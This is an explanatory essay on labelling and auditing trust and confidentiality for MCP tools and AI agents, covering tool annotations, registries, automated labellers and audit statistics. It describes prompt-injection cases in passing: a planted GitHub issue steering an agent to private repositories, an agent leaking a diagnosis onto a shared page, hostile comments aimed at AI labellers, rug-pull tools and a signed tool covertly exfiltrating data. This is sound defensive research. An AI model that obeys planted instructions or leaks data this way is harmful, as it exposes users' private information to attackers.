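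The difficulty with this came up when MCP's designers first discussed tool annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients (the parts of a host that talk to servers) could trust it. But he wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title, and especially annotations that describe how the tool behaves.

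The Model Context Protocol project describes its annotation design as a compromise. Under the specification, every annotation is a hint, and clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give each hint. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted because somebody installed it, so a hostile server author only has to persuade someone to install it.

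Honest tool authors have reasons to be lenient too. A tool marked "read-only" interrupts people less, so it seems to work better than a competing tool, and any leak happens at another company. Authors also can't know everywhere their tool will run. The project points out that "external" might mean anything beyond one computer or anything beyond a company's network, so an honest open-world annotation can be right for one customer and wrong for another.

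Hosmer's rule is stricter than it needs to be, though. If an untrusted server marks its own tool as destructive, a client can safely believe it, because a false warning leads at worst to an unnecessary prompt. Believing a false reassurance is more dangerous. A client could therefore accept warnings from any server, but reassurances only from servers it has good reason to trust. It would then use some of what the tool's author knows without depending on the author's honesty.

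### What SEP-1913 would add

MCP's existing annotations describe a tool, but one tool can return both a stranger's message and a confidential one. MCP's Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913) would let servers label a tool's results. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it after their companies ran into gaps in the annotations while using MCP in production.

According to Morrow's summary on the page for the related proposal *SEP-1862*, the new fields would let a server mark a result as sensitive, private, drawn from the open world or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. Each item in a list of search results could have its own marks. The host would carry the marks through the session, and sensitivity could rise but never fall. For example, a mail server could mark a stranger's message as open-world and a payslip as private, and the host could refuse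 to send the payslip to an open-world tool.

The labels would be more precise, but they would still come from the server. A malicious server that misrepresents its tools could also mislabel its results. If a server made a label too restrictive by mistake, the error would last for the whole session.

SEP-1913 has not become part of the standard. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a discussion group in April 2026, with Morrow and Reichel as facilitators, and still listed the proposal as a draft in July. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification, and one of its open questions is whether results should have annotations at all. For now, companies that want labels on results need a workaround, such as Microsoft's use of MCP's metadata field.

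### Registries and signed statements

A registry could check a tool's annotations against its source code once, for everyone. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* argues for this, with the registry as a broker of trust between authors and operators. A registry can also compare many tools and remove authors it catches lying, which a single customer can't do.

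Stacklok sells software for running MCP servers, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The idea also works less well for remote servers, which make up about half of the official registry. Their code runs on the author's machines, so a registry might check one version while the author runs another. Even a careful check would not show whether strangers can edit a particular customer's wiki.

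In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), Doshi, Hong and colleagues suggest that companies in open markets limit their agents to trusted vendors or have someone certify a tool's labels before using it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes how a host could check such a certificate. The signer cryptographically signs a statement of the server's clearance, which sets how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first tool call, the host checks that the signature is genuine, that the signer has the authority to vouch for the server, and that the clearance is high enough.

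The host then applies a separate, closed list of the tools the agent may use. A company could admit a mail server without letting the agent use the server's tool for deleting every message. The signature identifies who vouched for the server, so the company knows whom to hold responsible. It doesn't guarantee that the statement is true, since a careless signer can vouch for a bad server.

### The operator's work

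Operators know things that outside authors can't, such as which repositories hold secrets and which contractors can edit the company handbook. They also stand to lose customers and money. But turning what they know into labels takes a lot of work.

Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between an agent and MCP servers that send no labels of their own. To add a server, someone has to do three jobs for each tool:

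- Write an output schema, which describes the structure of the tool's results.
- Write a Python function that works out the results' labels from those of the arguments.
- Write a policy for the tool in the policy language Rego, or choose a built-in one.

Microsoft's example policy covers a tool that posts to a Teams channel. If the call arose in a trusted context, the gateway allows it. Otherwise, it compares the channel's current members with the people entitled to read the message. It allows the post if every member is entitled, and if not, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access to the content. Unlike a fixed "private" label, the policy stays correct as people join and leave the channel. But whoever writes it has to understand the Teams tool, its data format and the policy language Rego.

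The working servers in Afsar's random sample from the registry offered about 14 tools each. An operator with ten such servers would have about 140 tools and more than 400 of these jobs to do. Built-in policies would reduce that number, and similar tools could share code, but the operator would have to revisit the work when a server changed. When it published its post, Microsoft had configured only selected tools from its own Work IQ servers.

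SAMOS, the gateway in Ntousakis's thesis, requires much less because it labels tools instead of data. Each tool gets a high or low label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for the places it writes to. Optional annotations list what else the tool needs, such as network access or particular folders. The author supplies these labels, and the operator can add to or change them. The gateway then tracks the confidentiality of each session.

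Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack. The agent reads an issue in a public repository, which gives the session a low level. When the planted instruction makes the agent try to read a private repository, the gateway blocks the read. The same rule would block the agent from reading private documentation to fix a public bug, even if a developer wanted it to.

The single label also fits some tools badly, such as GitHub's file-reading tool, which can open both public and private repositories. Ntousakis proposes either making the tool return a label for each repository, which requires changing the tool, or splitting it in two, which relies on the agent's planner to choose the right version. SAMOS also has no integrity labels, so it treats a private mailbox as highly confidential but doesn't mark the strangers' emails inside it as untrusted.

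Ntousakis considers manual annotation the main limitation, because it may not scale and different people may label the same tool differently. The design also assumes that tools are honest, so the operator must find another way to exclude hostile ones.

### What a survey found about users

Users know what they want from a task, and they may be the only ones who know that an unfamiliar address belongs to a new accountant whose instructions the agent should follow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that asking users directly is more reliable than having a model infer their intentions, because their requests are often too vague to make those intentions clear.

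Their own survey suggests that labels are a poor way to get users' input. It covered 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins available by April 2026. Eight of the papers proposed some form of trust labelling, but none of the systems or plugins offered it to users. By contrast, 15 of the systems asked users to approve actions, and 16 let them set boundaries, such as which folders the agent could open.

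Of the eight designs Wang and colleagues cover, only two, CaMeL and PFI, have ordinary users assign the labels. The other six leave the job to developers, administrators or security experts, or automate part of it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of adoption to a mismatch with how people think. People can judge whether an action is risky, but they don't naturally think of a data source as something that carries trust. For example, it is easier to decide whether an agent should delete a folder than whether the company wiki is a trusted source. Effort alone doesn't explain the lack of adoption, they argue, because designs that need few labels weren't adopted either.

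This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues ran no user study, and other explanations also fit. FIDES and CaMeL only appeared in 2025, MCP has no agreed label format, and label checks stop agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. Any of these could have discouraged companies from using labels, however well users understood them.

The survey also counted only features that users can see or set, so it left out Salesforce, whose platform labels data internally without showing users the labels. It predates GitHub's workflow filter, which grades content without asking anyone to label each item. The finding is therefore better evidence against making users assign labels than against using labels at all.

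Users also tend to keep the permissions they have granted. Wang and colleagues found that choices such as "always allow" steadily widen what an agent may do, and that only two of the 21 systems had any way to narrow it. If users could mark sources as trusted, those marks would probably accumulate too. Users are better suited to approving single exceptions, when they can see exactly what the agent is about to do.

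### Data owners and rules about sources

For confidentiality, the person the data concerns has a strong claim to decide who may see it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works for Jane and knows the mental health diagnosis of a man called Mark. His former wife, Emily, creates a shared page and asks Jane to add professional notes. The agent treats this as ordinary teamwork and writes the diagnosis on the page.

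Their defence, FlowSeal, labels the diagnosis as Mark's because of where the record came from, so the agent doesn't have to recognise that the information is sensitive. Software outside the agent's model then checks everything the agent writes or shares. Against attacks like Emily's, FlowSeal cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% with the best other defence. A language model still compares the proposed text with the protected records, so text that should be blocked can occasionally get through.

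Ownership is a bad guide to integrity because attackers own their own emails. A rule based on who can write to a source works better. GitHub's rule for public and private repositories is one example, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. Such rules are quick and consistent, and an attacker can't get an exception through persuasion.

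Rules that give a whole site one label can be too coarse. A news article and its reader comments come from the same site, but strangers wrote the comments. The operator could label each part of the page separately, but that would mean writing more rules, with more chances to get one wrong. The position paper lists how finely to label text as an open problem. If a rule is wrong, only the people who wrote it can be held responsible.

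### Automated labellers and their accuracy

Software can read more code than an operator's staff can. IBM Research describes a method for inferring labels for MCP-based agents. The method first analyses the source code and libraries to find what the agent can do and how it handles data, then adds details from the deployment settings. Finally, it runs the agent in a controlled environment and monitors network traffic and files to check the inferred labels.

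Each stage can correct the others. Code might include an upload function that the settings disable, and a test run might reveal a connection that the code analysis missed. But a test run covers only the behaviour it triggers, and a hostile tool could behave well until the test is over. IBM Research expects the combination to improve accuracy, but its summary gives no figures.

*AgentBound* (2025) tested its own software on a related task, listing the permissions that MCP servers need, such as network access. The researchers compared the software's lists for 48 servers with lists written by people. The lists matched exactly for 28 servers. Fourteen differed by one permission, four by two, one by three and one by four.

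The worst list still scored 76.5%, which implies that the researchers counted 17 possible permissions for each of the 48 servers, or 816 decisions in total. The software got 29 of those decisions wrong (3.6%), but 20 of the servers (42%) had at least one error. The lower figure makes the software look better than it would to an operator, because most servers need few permissions and many of the decisions are easy.

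The most detailed results come from Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*. To trace attacks after they happened, they had to label the functions in an application's code. A function was "external" if it brought in information from outside the application, such as a web page, and "internal" if it used the application's own memory or stored documents.

A language model received each function's code, the code that called it and written guidance. It had to judge every call in the function separately and could answer that it lacked the evidence to decide. Software then combined the answers into a proposed label for a developer to review. The process left 504 of 2,719 functions (18.5%) across five applications undecided. Among the other 2,215, it missed no function that needed a label. It wrongly gave the external label to 4.19% of the functions that shouldn't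 have had that label, and the internal label to 0.78% of those that shouldn't have had that one.

Those error rates look low because few functions needed a label. The model proposed 200 external labels. If T of them were correct and the model missed none, then

0.0419 × (2,215 − T) = 200 − T

which gives T ≈ 112. About 88 of the 200 external labels were therefore wrong, and by the same calculation so were about 17 of the 37 internal ones. A developer would have to remove nearly half of the proposed labels, as well as settle the 504 undecided cases. This is still far less work than labelling 2,719 functions from scratch.

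Finding all of about 112 external functions is encouraging, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. "External" also doesn't mean "untrusted". The researchers counted the user's own messages as external, while an internal document store may contain text that an attacker planted. Someone would still have to decide which sources to trust.

Whether a label is wrong can depend on how "external" is defined. The coding agent aider has a function that checks a public software library for a newer version of aider. The model labelled this function external because it fetches something from the internet. The researchers counted this as an error because the version number isn't information for the user's task, but a cautious security team might have kept the label.

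Automated labellers that use language models are also vulnerable because they read code comments and descriptions written by a tool's author, and a hostile author could plant instructions there. The researchers' prompt tells the model not to let comments override its instructions. But developers already give agents similar warnings, and trust labels are needed because those warnings are unreliable. It is therefore safer to have people review the proposed labels, as Ji and colleagues do, even though their model's labels closely agreed with people's.

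### Working out which labels are needed

Operators could also save work by labelling only what matters to a particular agent. Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and other complex systems. It starts from the harm an organisation wants to avoid and works back to the rules and labels that would prevent it.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, in its email to colleagues, mentions the treatment. The analysis would go through these steps:

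1. List the people affected, here the user and the colleagues.
2. List what each of them values, such as the user's privacy.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as colleagues learning about the treatment.
4. Find the behaviour that could cause the loss, here putting private details in an email.
5. Write a requirement, then a rule that software can enforce: the email tool must not receive data that is private to the recipient.

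As the last step also shows, the rule needs a confidentiality label on calendar events and a label on the email tool showing that it sends data out. Doshi and colleagues would require every MCP server to declare its tools' capabilities, how confidential its data is and how trustworthy its output is. A server could also declare "unsure", and the host would then ask the user.

The method identifies which labels an operator needs but doesn't determine their values. Using a formal model, Doshi and colleagues confirmed that their rules block the leak while still letting the agent reschedule meetings. They assumed the labels were correct, so the result doesn't show how accurately people or servers would assign them.

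### What original classification suggests

An operator could divide the work as American agencies divide original and derivative classification. A few named staff could write a rule for each type of data, such as "text in public issues is untrusted", and record their reasons. Software would then apply the rules, so nobody would forget to copy a mark or misread a vague entry. The Python functions in Microsoft's gateway are in effect classification guides that a computer can run. But a mistake in a rule would immediately affect every item the rule covered.

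Government classifiers work for the same state, and people who reuse a secret document must follow its markings. That rule would be unsafe for labels from tool authors, because a tool author may be an attacker. An agent that followed every label it received would have to accept the attacker's "trusted" label.

AI agents can also need labels much faster than government agencies do. In fiscal 2014, agencies across the whole government made about two and a half derivative classification decisions per second. If a company ran 10,000 agents and each read one item per second, they would need as many labels in just over two hours as those agencies needed all year. People can write the rules for such a system but can't label each item themselves.

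An operator who is unsure whether strangers can write to a file should mark it untrusted, because one wrong "trusted" label can let an attacker in. The government's rule of leaving information unclassified in doubtful cases is the wrong model for integrity labels, since it defaults to the less restrictive label.

### Letting authors tighten and operators loosen

These differences suggest a division of labour. Authors could make a label more restrictive but never less, only operators could loosen one, and anything without an operator's label would count as untrusted. Let o be the operator's label and a the author's. If the operator has set no label, o is the top of the lattice, (untrusted, private), and if the author has set none, a is the bottom, (trusted, public). The label in force is

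o ⊔ a

The join is always at least as restrictive as o, so no author can override the operator in the permissive direction. For integrity, it works like this:

| Operator's label | Author's label | Label in force |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Trusted | None | Trusted |
| Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted |

The same principle can apply to MCP's tool annotations. A host would accept a "destructive" label from any server, but would accept a "read-only" label only after the operator had confirmed it.

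An honest author can now catch an operator's mistake. Suppose a tool returns strangers' text, the operator has a 5% chance of wrongly marking it trusted, and the tool's author has a 15% chance of failing to warn that it is untrusted. If their mistakes are independent, the wrong label takes effect 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of the time. A hostile author never gives the warning, which leaves the risk at 5%. These rates are illustrative, and if both people relied on the same misleading description, their mistakes would often coincide.

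Restrictive errors become more common, because a mistake by either the author or the operator is enough to leave a tool untrusted. If each wrongly restricts 2% of trustworthy tools, about 4% end up untrusted. Tools that the operator hasn't labelled yet are a much larger problem. If only half have an operator's label, more than half of the trustworthy tools will count as untrusted, however well their authors labelled them.

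Operators would then be under pressure to clear the backlog by marking whole servers as trusted. The only remaining check would be authors' warnings, which hostile authors don't give. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that badly configured tool declarations can create false assurance. Operators could do better by reviewing authors' labels and automated proposals as drafts, starting with the tools their agents need most. They could also let software loosen labels within limits they set, as with the ceilings in APPA.

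Under the rule, authors would have less reason to label their tools, because a truthful "untrusted" label can only make a tool less convenient, while a rival who gives no label keeps whatever trust the operator grants. A registry could counter this by listing only labeled tools. The operator's approval would also have to lapse when a tool changes. Otherwise an author could win approval for a harmless version and then release one that returns strangers' text.

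Operators need to be able to tighten labels as well. GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification* has a built-in list of trusted identities. A setting lets workflow authors add automated accounts to that list but not remove the built-in entries. An organisation that distrusted a built-in identity would need another way to exclude it.

The rule also assumes that the operator and the user are different people. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both, and would have to decide without a security team whether each tool deserves trust. They could borrow labels from a registry or an employer, but would then rely on someone who doesn't know what is on the computer. If they left everything unlabelled, the agent would be safer but would often stop to ask for permission.

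## How audits could catch wrong agent labels

An operator can audit its agents' labels by checking a sample, working out what each label should be, and correcting the errors. It can then trace what the errors have affected, and check again when tools or data change. The operator can use statistics to decide how many labels to check and to estimate how many errors the auditors missed. Some tool directories already review annotations and look for changes, but relabelling every copy of a wrongly labelled item is still a research idea.

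### How many labels to check

An agent's operator can draw a random sample of the agent's labels, because its software stores them and can list them. GAO could not sample the Defense Department's classified documents this way because it had no count of them.

If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n labels contains at least one wrong one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding an error when 1% of labels are wrong, the auditor needs

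n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 labels. At an error rate of 5%, 59 labels are enough, while a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. An auditor who checks 299 labels and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong label in the sample. One who recognises only 90% of them would need 332.

The labels also have to come from separate decisions, since checking 299 emails labelled by one rule mostly tests the same rule 299 times. An audit works better if it samples rules and tools first, then a few items under each.

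### Why some labels deserve more checks

Permissive errors can only occur among labels that permit something, such as "trusted", "public" or "read-only", and such labels may be a small minority. Suppose an operator has 10,000 labels, of which 1,000 say "trusted", and 20 of those are wrong. If an auditor draws a random sample of 299 from the whole list, it has only a 46% chance of including any of the 20. If the auditor draws all 299 from the "trusted" labels, the chance rises to 99.9%.

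Within that group, the auditor could check more of the labels on tools that send data out or move money, and on sources that agents read often. The sample should still include some restrictive labels, because wrong ones stop agents from doing legitimate work.

An uneven sample needs a correction before it can give an overall error rate. Suppose the auditor finds 4 errors in 200 "trusted" labels (2%) and 5 in 100 "untrusted" ones (5%). Simply adding them up gives 9 errors in 300, or 3%. But "untrusted" labels make up 90% of the operator's list, so the estimate should be

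0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.7%

### Working out the right label

To judge a label, the auditor needs a written rule, such as "mark a source trusted only if nobody outside the company can write to it". The auditor also needs evidence about the source or tool, and each kind of evidence is incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (name, description, inputs) | What the author says the tool does | How the tool processes outside text |
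| Source code | Where data comes from and what happens to it | Whether the live server runs that code |
| Running behaviour | What the tool returned in the test | Behaviour the test did not trigger |
| Execution logs | What the agent actually read and did | Paths no agent has taken yet, and unrecorded steps |

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an auditor's view changes with better evidence. Their program, MCPSEC, flagged 143 tools based on metadata and wrote an attack scenario for each. Human reviewers found 85.3% of the scenarios plausible when they saw the same metadata, and 73.4% after they read the source code. In most of the scenarios they downgraded, the code reduced the outside text to something like a count or a status code, or reworked it so that a planted instruction would not survive. Only six of the 143 tools had an effective filter.

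When the reviewers then ran the tools, nine of the 105 whose scenarios still looked plausible from the code returned no outside data. Reading code and running it can therefore give different answers, and a test with ordinary inputs doesn't settle which answer is right for unusual inputs.

In this experiment, reading source code mainly removed false alarms. The reviewers read code only for tools that MCPSEC had flagged, so the comparison doesn't show how many missed tools a wider code review would have found. Some servers also provide no code to read. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16%) offered a remote address but no package or source repository. Checking metadata is cheap, at an average of $1.65 per server.

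To confirm that a tool could carry an attack, the researchers planted a harmless marker, a fixed string of characters, in an outside source they controlled. If the marker came back in the tool's output, they replaced it with attack text inside their own copy of the server, so no attack text reached a public service. An operator could check a "trusted" label the same way, by having someone without special access submit a marker and seeing whether it appears in data marked "trusted".

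Such a test would catch the customer-feedback file described earlier, which a nightly job filled from a public web form. The tool that reads the file would look normal in its metadata, code and behaviour. The error lies in who can write to the file, so the auditor would have to submit something through the form or find out where the job gets its text.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an automated checker has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of wrong labels, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of correct ones. If 2% of 1,000 labels are wrong, the checker will flag 18 of the 20 wrong labels and 49 of the 980 correct ones. The share of alarms that are right, known as the positive predictive value, is

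18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

Most alarms are false because correct labels so heavily outnumber wrong ones. If 10% of the labels were wrong, 67% of the same checker's alarms would be right. If a second checker with the same accuracy reviewed the original 67 alarms and made independent mistakes, about 87% of the alarms it confirmed would be right. But the two checkers together would find only about 16 of the 20 errors.

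*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured false alarms from a scanner that searched the code of 14,353 MCP servers for security weaknesses. Hand checks confirmed 93% of the scanner's findings about software dependencies without a fixed version, but only 17% of those about command injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run commands. Correcting for false alarms cut the estimated share of servers with command injection flaws from 1.06% to 0.18%.

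Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two (1.7%) contained a real problem. The scanner had passed more than 244,000 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed problems in about 4,000 of them. By comparison, it reported 4,719 findings, many of them false. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they show why an auditor should sample the labels that a checker passes as well as those it flags.

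### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two auditors can estimate how many errors they both missed by checking the same labels separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second auditor found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If that auditor also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. The general formula is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

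where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap. The auditors found 36 different errors between them, so about four remain.

This estimate assumes that the second auditor is no more likely to find an error the first auditor found than one the first missed. But some errors are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Both auditors may also miss the same errors. Suppose another 20 labels are wrong because customers can write to databases that both auditors believe are internal. Neither list changes, so the formula still gives 40, but the true total is 60.

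MCPSEC flagged 143 tools, and the simpler agent that Zhang and colleagues compared it with flagged 98, with 97 in common. The formula gives a total of about 144, which matches the number of different tools they flagged and suggests that they missed almost nothing. But both used the same language model and read the same metadata, so a misleading description could have caused both to miss the same tool. Many flags may also have been false alarms. Auditors who use different methods, such as one who reads code and one who plants markers, are less likely to miss the same problems.

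An operator can test an auditor more directly by planting labels it knows to be wrong and counting how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated sensitivity is 75%. If the same audit also finds 30 real errors, the estimated total number of real errors is 30 / 0.75 = 40. With only 20 planted errors, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 53% to 89%, which puts the total between about 34 and 57.

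Errors planted to test an auditor have to be as hard to find as real ones. An auditor who spots a public web page marked "trusted" may still miss a trusted-looking file that contains text copied from a web form. The operator should plant the errors in a separate copy of the system, since a false "trusted" label in the live system would be a real weakness. Adding some unusual but correct labels would show how often the auditor raises false alarms.

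### Correcting labels without creating new errors

An operator that automatically changed every flagged label to "untrusted" would correct 18 errors in the example above but create 49 new ones, because about 5% of the correct labels would become too restrictive. If an agent then read 20 separately labelled sources that all deserved trust, the chance that at least one was wrongly labelled "untrusted" would be 64%. A person should therefore confirm most alarms, although the operator could temporarily restrict a tool that could do serious damage.

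Once someone has confirmed an error, the operator should correct the rule that produced it, or the rule will give the next item the same wrong label. The system should also record the old label and when and why it changed, so that investigators can work out which agents relied on it. The CIA's reviewers often could not edit the documents in which they found errors, so an agent auditor needs either the power to change labels or someone who must act on the findings.

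### Finding everything a wrong label has affected

Copies and summaries keep their old labels after an operator corrects the source. To find them, the operator needs provenance records, which show which earlier items each new item came from. The records form a graph, with a link from each source to everything the agent derived from it. Software can start at the corrected item, follow the links forward and recalculate each label as the join of its sources' labels:

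L(x) = L(s₁) ⊔ L(s₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(sₖ)

Suppose the operator changes the feedback file from "trusted" to "untrusted", and an agent has saved three notes.

| Item | Sources | Old integrity label | New integrity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on customers' requests | Feedback file | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Release plan | Note on customers' requests, deployment settings | Trusted | Untrusted |
| List of servers | Deployment settings | Trusted | Trusted |

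The software has to update the note before the release plan, because the plan's label depends on the note's. It can't just copy the new label to every item it reaches. If the operator later found the feedback file trustworthy after all, an item that also drew on a stranger's email should still stay untrusted. If a person had approved an item because they believed the file was safe, someone would need to reconsider that approval.

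The operator can also use the graph to find past actions that depended on the wrong label. It can't relabel a release note it has already published, but it can take the note down and replace any passwords the note revealed.

These audits depend on complete records. Each item needs a permanent identifier, each change to a source needs its own version, and the system has to keep the links between items when the agent summarises notes or passes them to another agent. If the system records each link 95% of the time, it has only a 77% chance of tracing an item five links away along a single path. Relabelling also has no effect unless the memory software checks the new labels when it retrieves an item.

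*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes sources that influenced an action from those that justified it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it, so auditors correcting labels have to trace the sources that influenced the action, not just those the agent cites. The survey found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance, and few systems reported to protect their logs against tampering.

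Existing designs do parts of this work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) links each argument of a tool call to the data it came from and treats an unidentified source as hostile. That default is safe, but a missing record could block legitimate work. *PACMI* (2026) traces how new evidence affects an agent's older memories. For example, a travel plan may no longer be valid if its hotel is sold out. The software can withhold memories derived from an invalid one, but the benchmark didn't test that function. PACMI also tracks whether memories are still valid, which is different from whether their sources deserve trust.

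Links between items may not reveal an attacker who changes which memories the agent finds. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) describes shared memories in which any writer can add connections that affect what a search returns. The agent might then retrieve a genuine note because of an attacker's connection, and the note's own record would show nothing wrong. Tracking this influence too would keep the labels safe, but it would bring back label creep, because the software would have to list everyone who can write to the memory as a source of every result.

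### Why an approval does not last

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, uses the established term "rug pull" for a tool that changes its behaviour after an initial audit. Honest developers also change their tools, and either kind of change can make a correct label wrong.

Kraishan compared successive published versions of 8,900 servers. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed their descriptions, packages or remote addresses, and 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Most of the moves were probably routine, but the registry doesn't show whether a move was routine or a takeover. It also keeps no record of earlier tool definitions, so an auditor can't use it to see how a server's tools have changed.

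Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the whole registry for 89 days, including servers with only one version, and found much less change. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and the short description changed for only 3.3% of servers. Three-quarters of entries did not change during the study.

When Bharti simulated rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often, this caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had any past description changes to rank by, and about half of all description changes came from servers too new to have a history. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, a short code that changes whenever the text does, and rechecking a server when its hash changes. At the registry's size, that meant about 39 checks a day. A weekly check of every server as a backup would add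 about 2,700 a day.

An audit can be out of date from the start. Bharti ran a scanner that had stored 18,543 verdicts, and 747 of them (4%) applied to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of these 747 verdicts were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it had read an old copy of the registry.

### What pinning and signing establish

Comparing tool descriptions can't reveal a change in the code behind them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two versions of DBHub, a database tool, whose relevant descriptions were identical. In read-only mode, the older version let a call change the database, while the newer one refused the same call. A "read-only" label based on that mode would have been correct only for the newer version.

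An operator can pin a tool, allowing only a specified version to run. This prevents unexpected upgrades but doesn't correct a wrong label. An operator who had pinned the older version of DBHub would have kept the flaw. Pinning also may not prevent changes elsewhere, such as in a package the tool depends on or an outside service it contacts.

In *ProbeID* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over 11 weeks. Seven gave different responses although their pinned versions hadn't changed. A changed response is a good reason to check a tool's label, though the label may still be correct.

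ProbeID detects such changes by storing a trusted version's responses to a set of test inputs, then repeating a random selection of the tests later. If an altered tool responds differently to 5% of the inputs, 59 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. Repeating the tests can't expose a change that none of the stored inputs trigger. Two altered tools in the experiments passed every time for this reason, although they gave wrong results in an agent's actual work. The method also can't detect a tool that secretly copies data elsewhere while giving the usual responses.

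A digital signature shows who published a release and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the release does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool kept confidential data from earlier calls and hid it in later requests to a permitted website. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a security tool from Meta, blocked direct transfers to a forbidden address but missed this leak in every trial. Such a tool can also cause wrong labels if a system labels each result based only on the current call's inputs. The system would mark a result "public" when those inputs were public, even if the result contained a secret from an earlier call.

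### Who should audit, and who can object

Government audits show a trade-off between independence and knowledge. The CIA's reviewers knew the work but were assessing their own employer, while GAO's auditors were independent but may have known less about it. An operator could ask the people who built an agent to explain each label in writing, and have someone outside their team decide whether the label is right. The auditor should choose the sample, rather than the team under review.

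The auditor's incentives also affect which errors an audit catches. A product team that wants its agent to finish more tasks has a reason to excuse a false "trusted" label. A security team judged only on the attacks it prevents could mark everything "untrusted". If the operator measures both kinds of error and rewards people for finding either, neither team can look successful by shifting all its labels in one direction.

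People affected by a label need a way to challenge it. For restrictive errors, the message that reports a blocked action could include a button for requesting a review. The label should stay in force until someone completes the review, because otherwise an attacker could remove it just by complaining. Reports of permissive errors are more likely to come from security researchers or from people whose data has leaked. After a credible report, the operator could restrict the label immediately and then investigate.

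A formal right to challenge may not be enough, since government employees rarely use theirs. The people best placed to notice an error need access to the label and a reason to report the error.

### What exists today

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describe the most developed checks on annotations. OpenAI requires developers who want to list a tool in its public directory to explain why each annotation matches the tool's behaviour. After publication, it periodically compares the live tool's description, inputs and annotations with the approved ones. If a definition has changed, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. But OpenAI stores only the definition, so changes to the server's code take effect before any scan can find them. Developers can appeal if OpenAI rejects or removes their plugin, and users can report a plugin as harmful or misleading.

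Anthropic also requires annotations in its directory, where they directly affect permissions. Claude can use a read-only tool without asking the user each time, but it must always ask before using a destructive one. Every server goes through an automated scan, but reviewers test each tool only for listings that receive a "Verified" label. Developers can change a listed server's tools without resubmitting it. An older version of Anthropic's page *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was no scheduled re-review, and the current version no longer includes that sentence. Plugins, by contrast, are scanned again each time the developer changes their files.

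Neither directory's published criteria require an audit of trust labels. OpenAI tells developers to mark a tool closed-world if it stays within a private account or workspace. A tool that only reads a user's mailbox could therefore pass review as read-only and closed-world, even though strangers wrote much of the mail.

Other protections are at an earlier stage. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a hash of each tool's description and input format, with an alert if either changes. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed tool definitions for MCP, but it is a draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

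| Audit step | Status for agents |
|---|---|
| Reviewing tool annotations | In use in public directories |
| Comparing live definitions with approved ones | In use at OpenAI |
| Testing whether outside text reaches the model | Research, including MCPSEC |
| Repeating tests to detect changed behaviour | Research, including ProbeID |
| Tracing an action back to its sources | Research prototypes |
| Relabelling every affected copy | Proposal, with related but untested code in PACMI |
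| Random audits of trust labels, with planted errors | Proposal, with no published example apparent |
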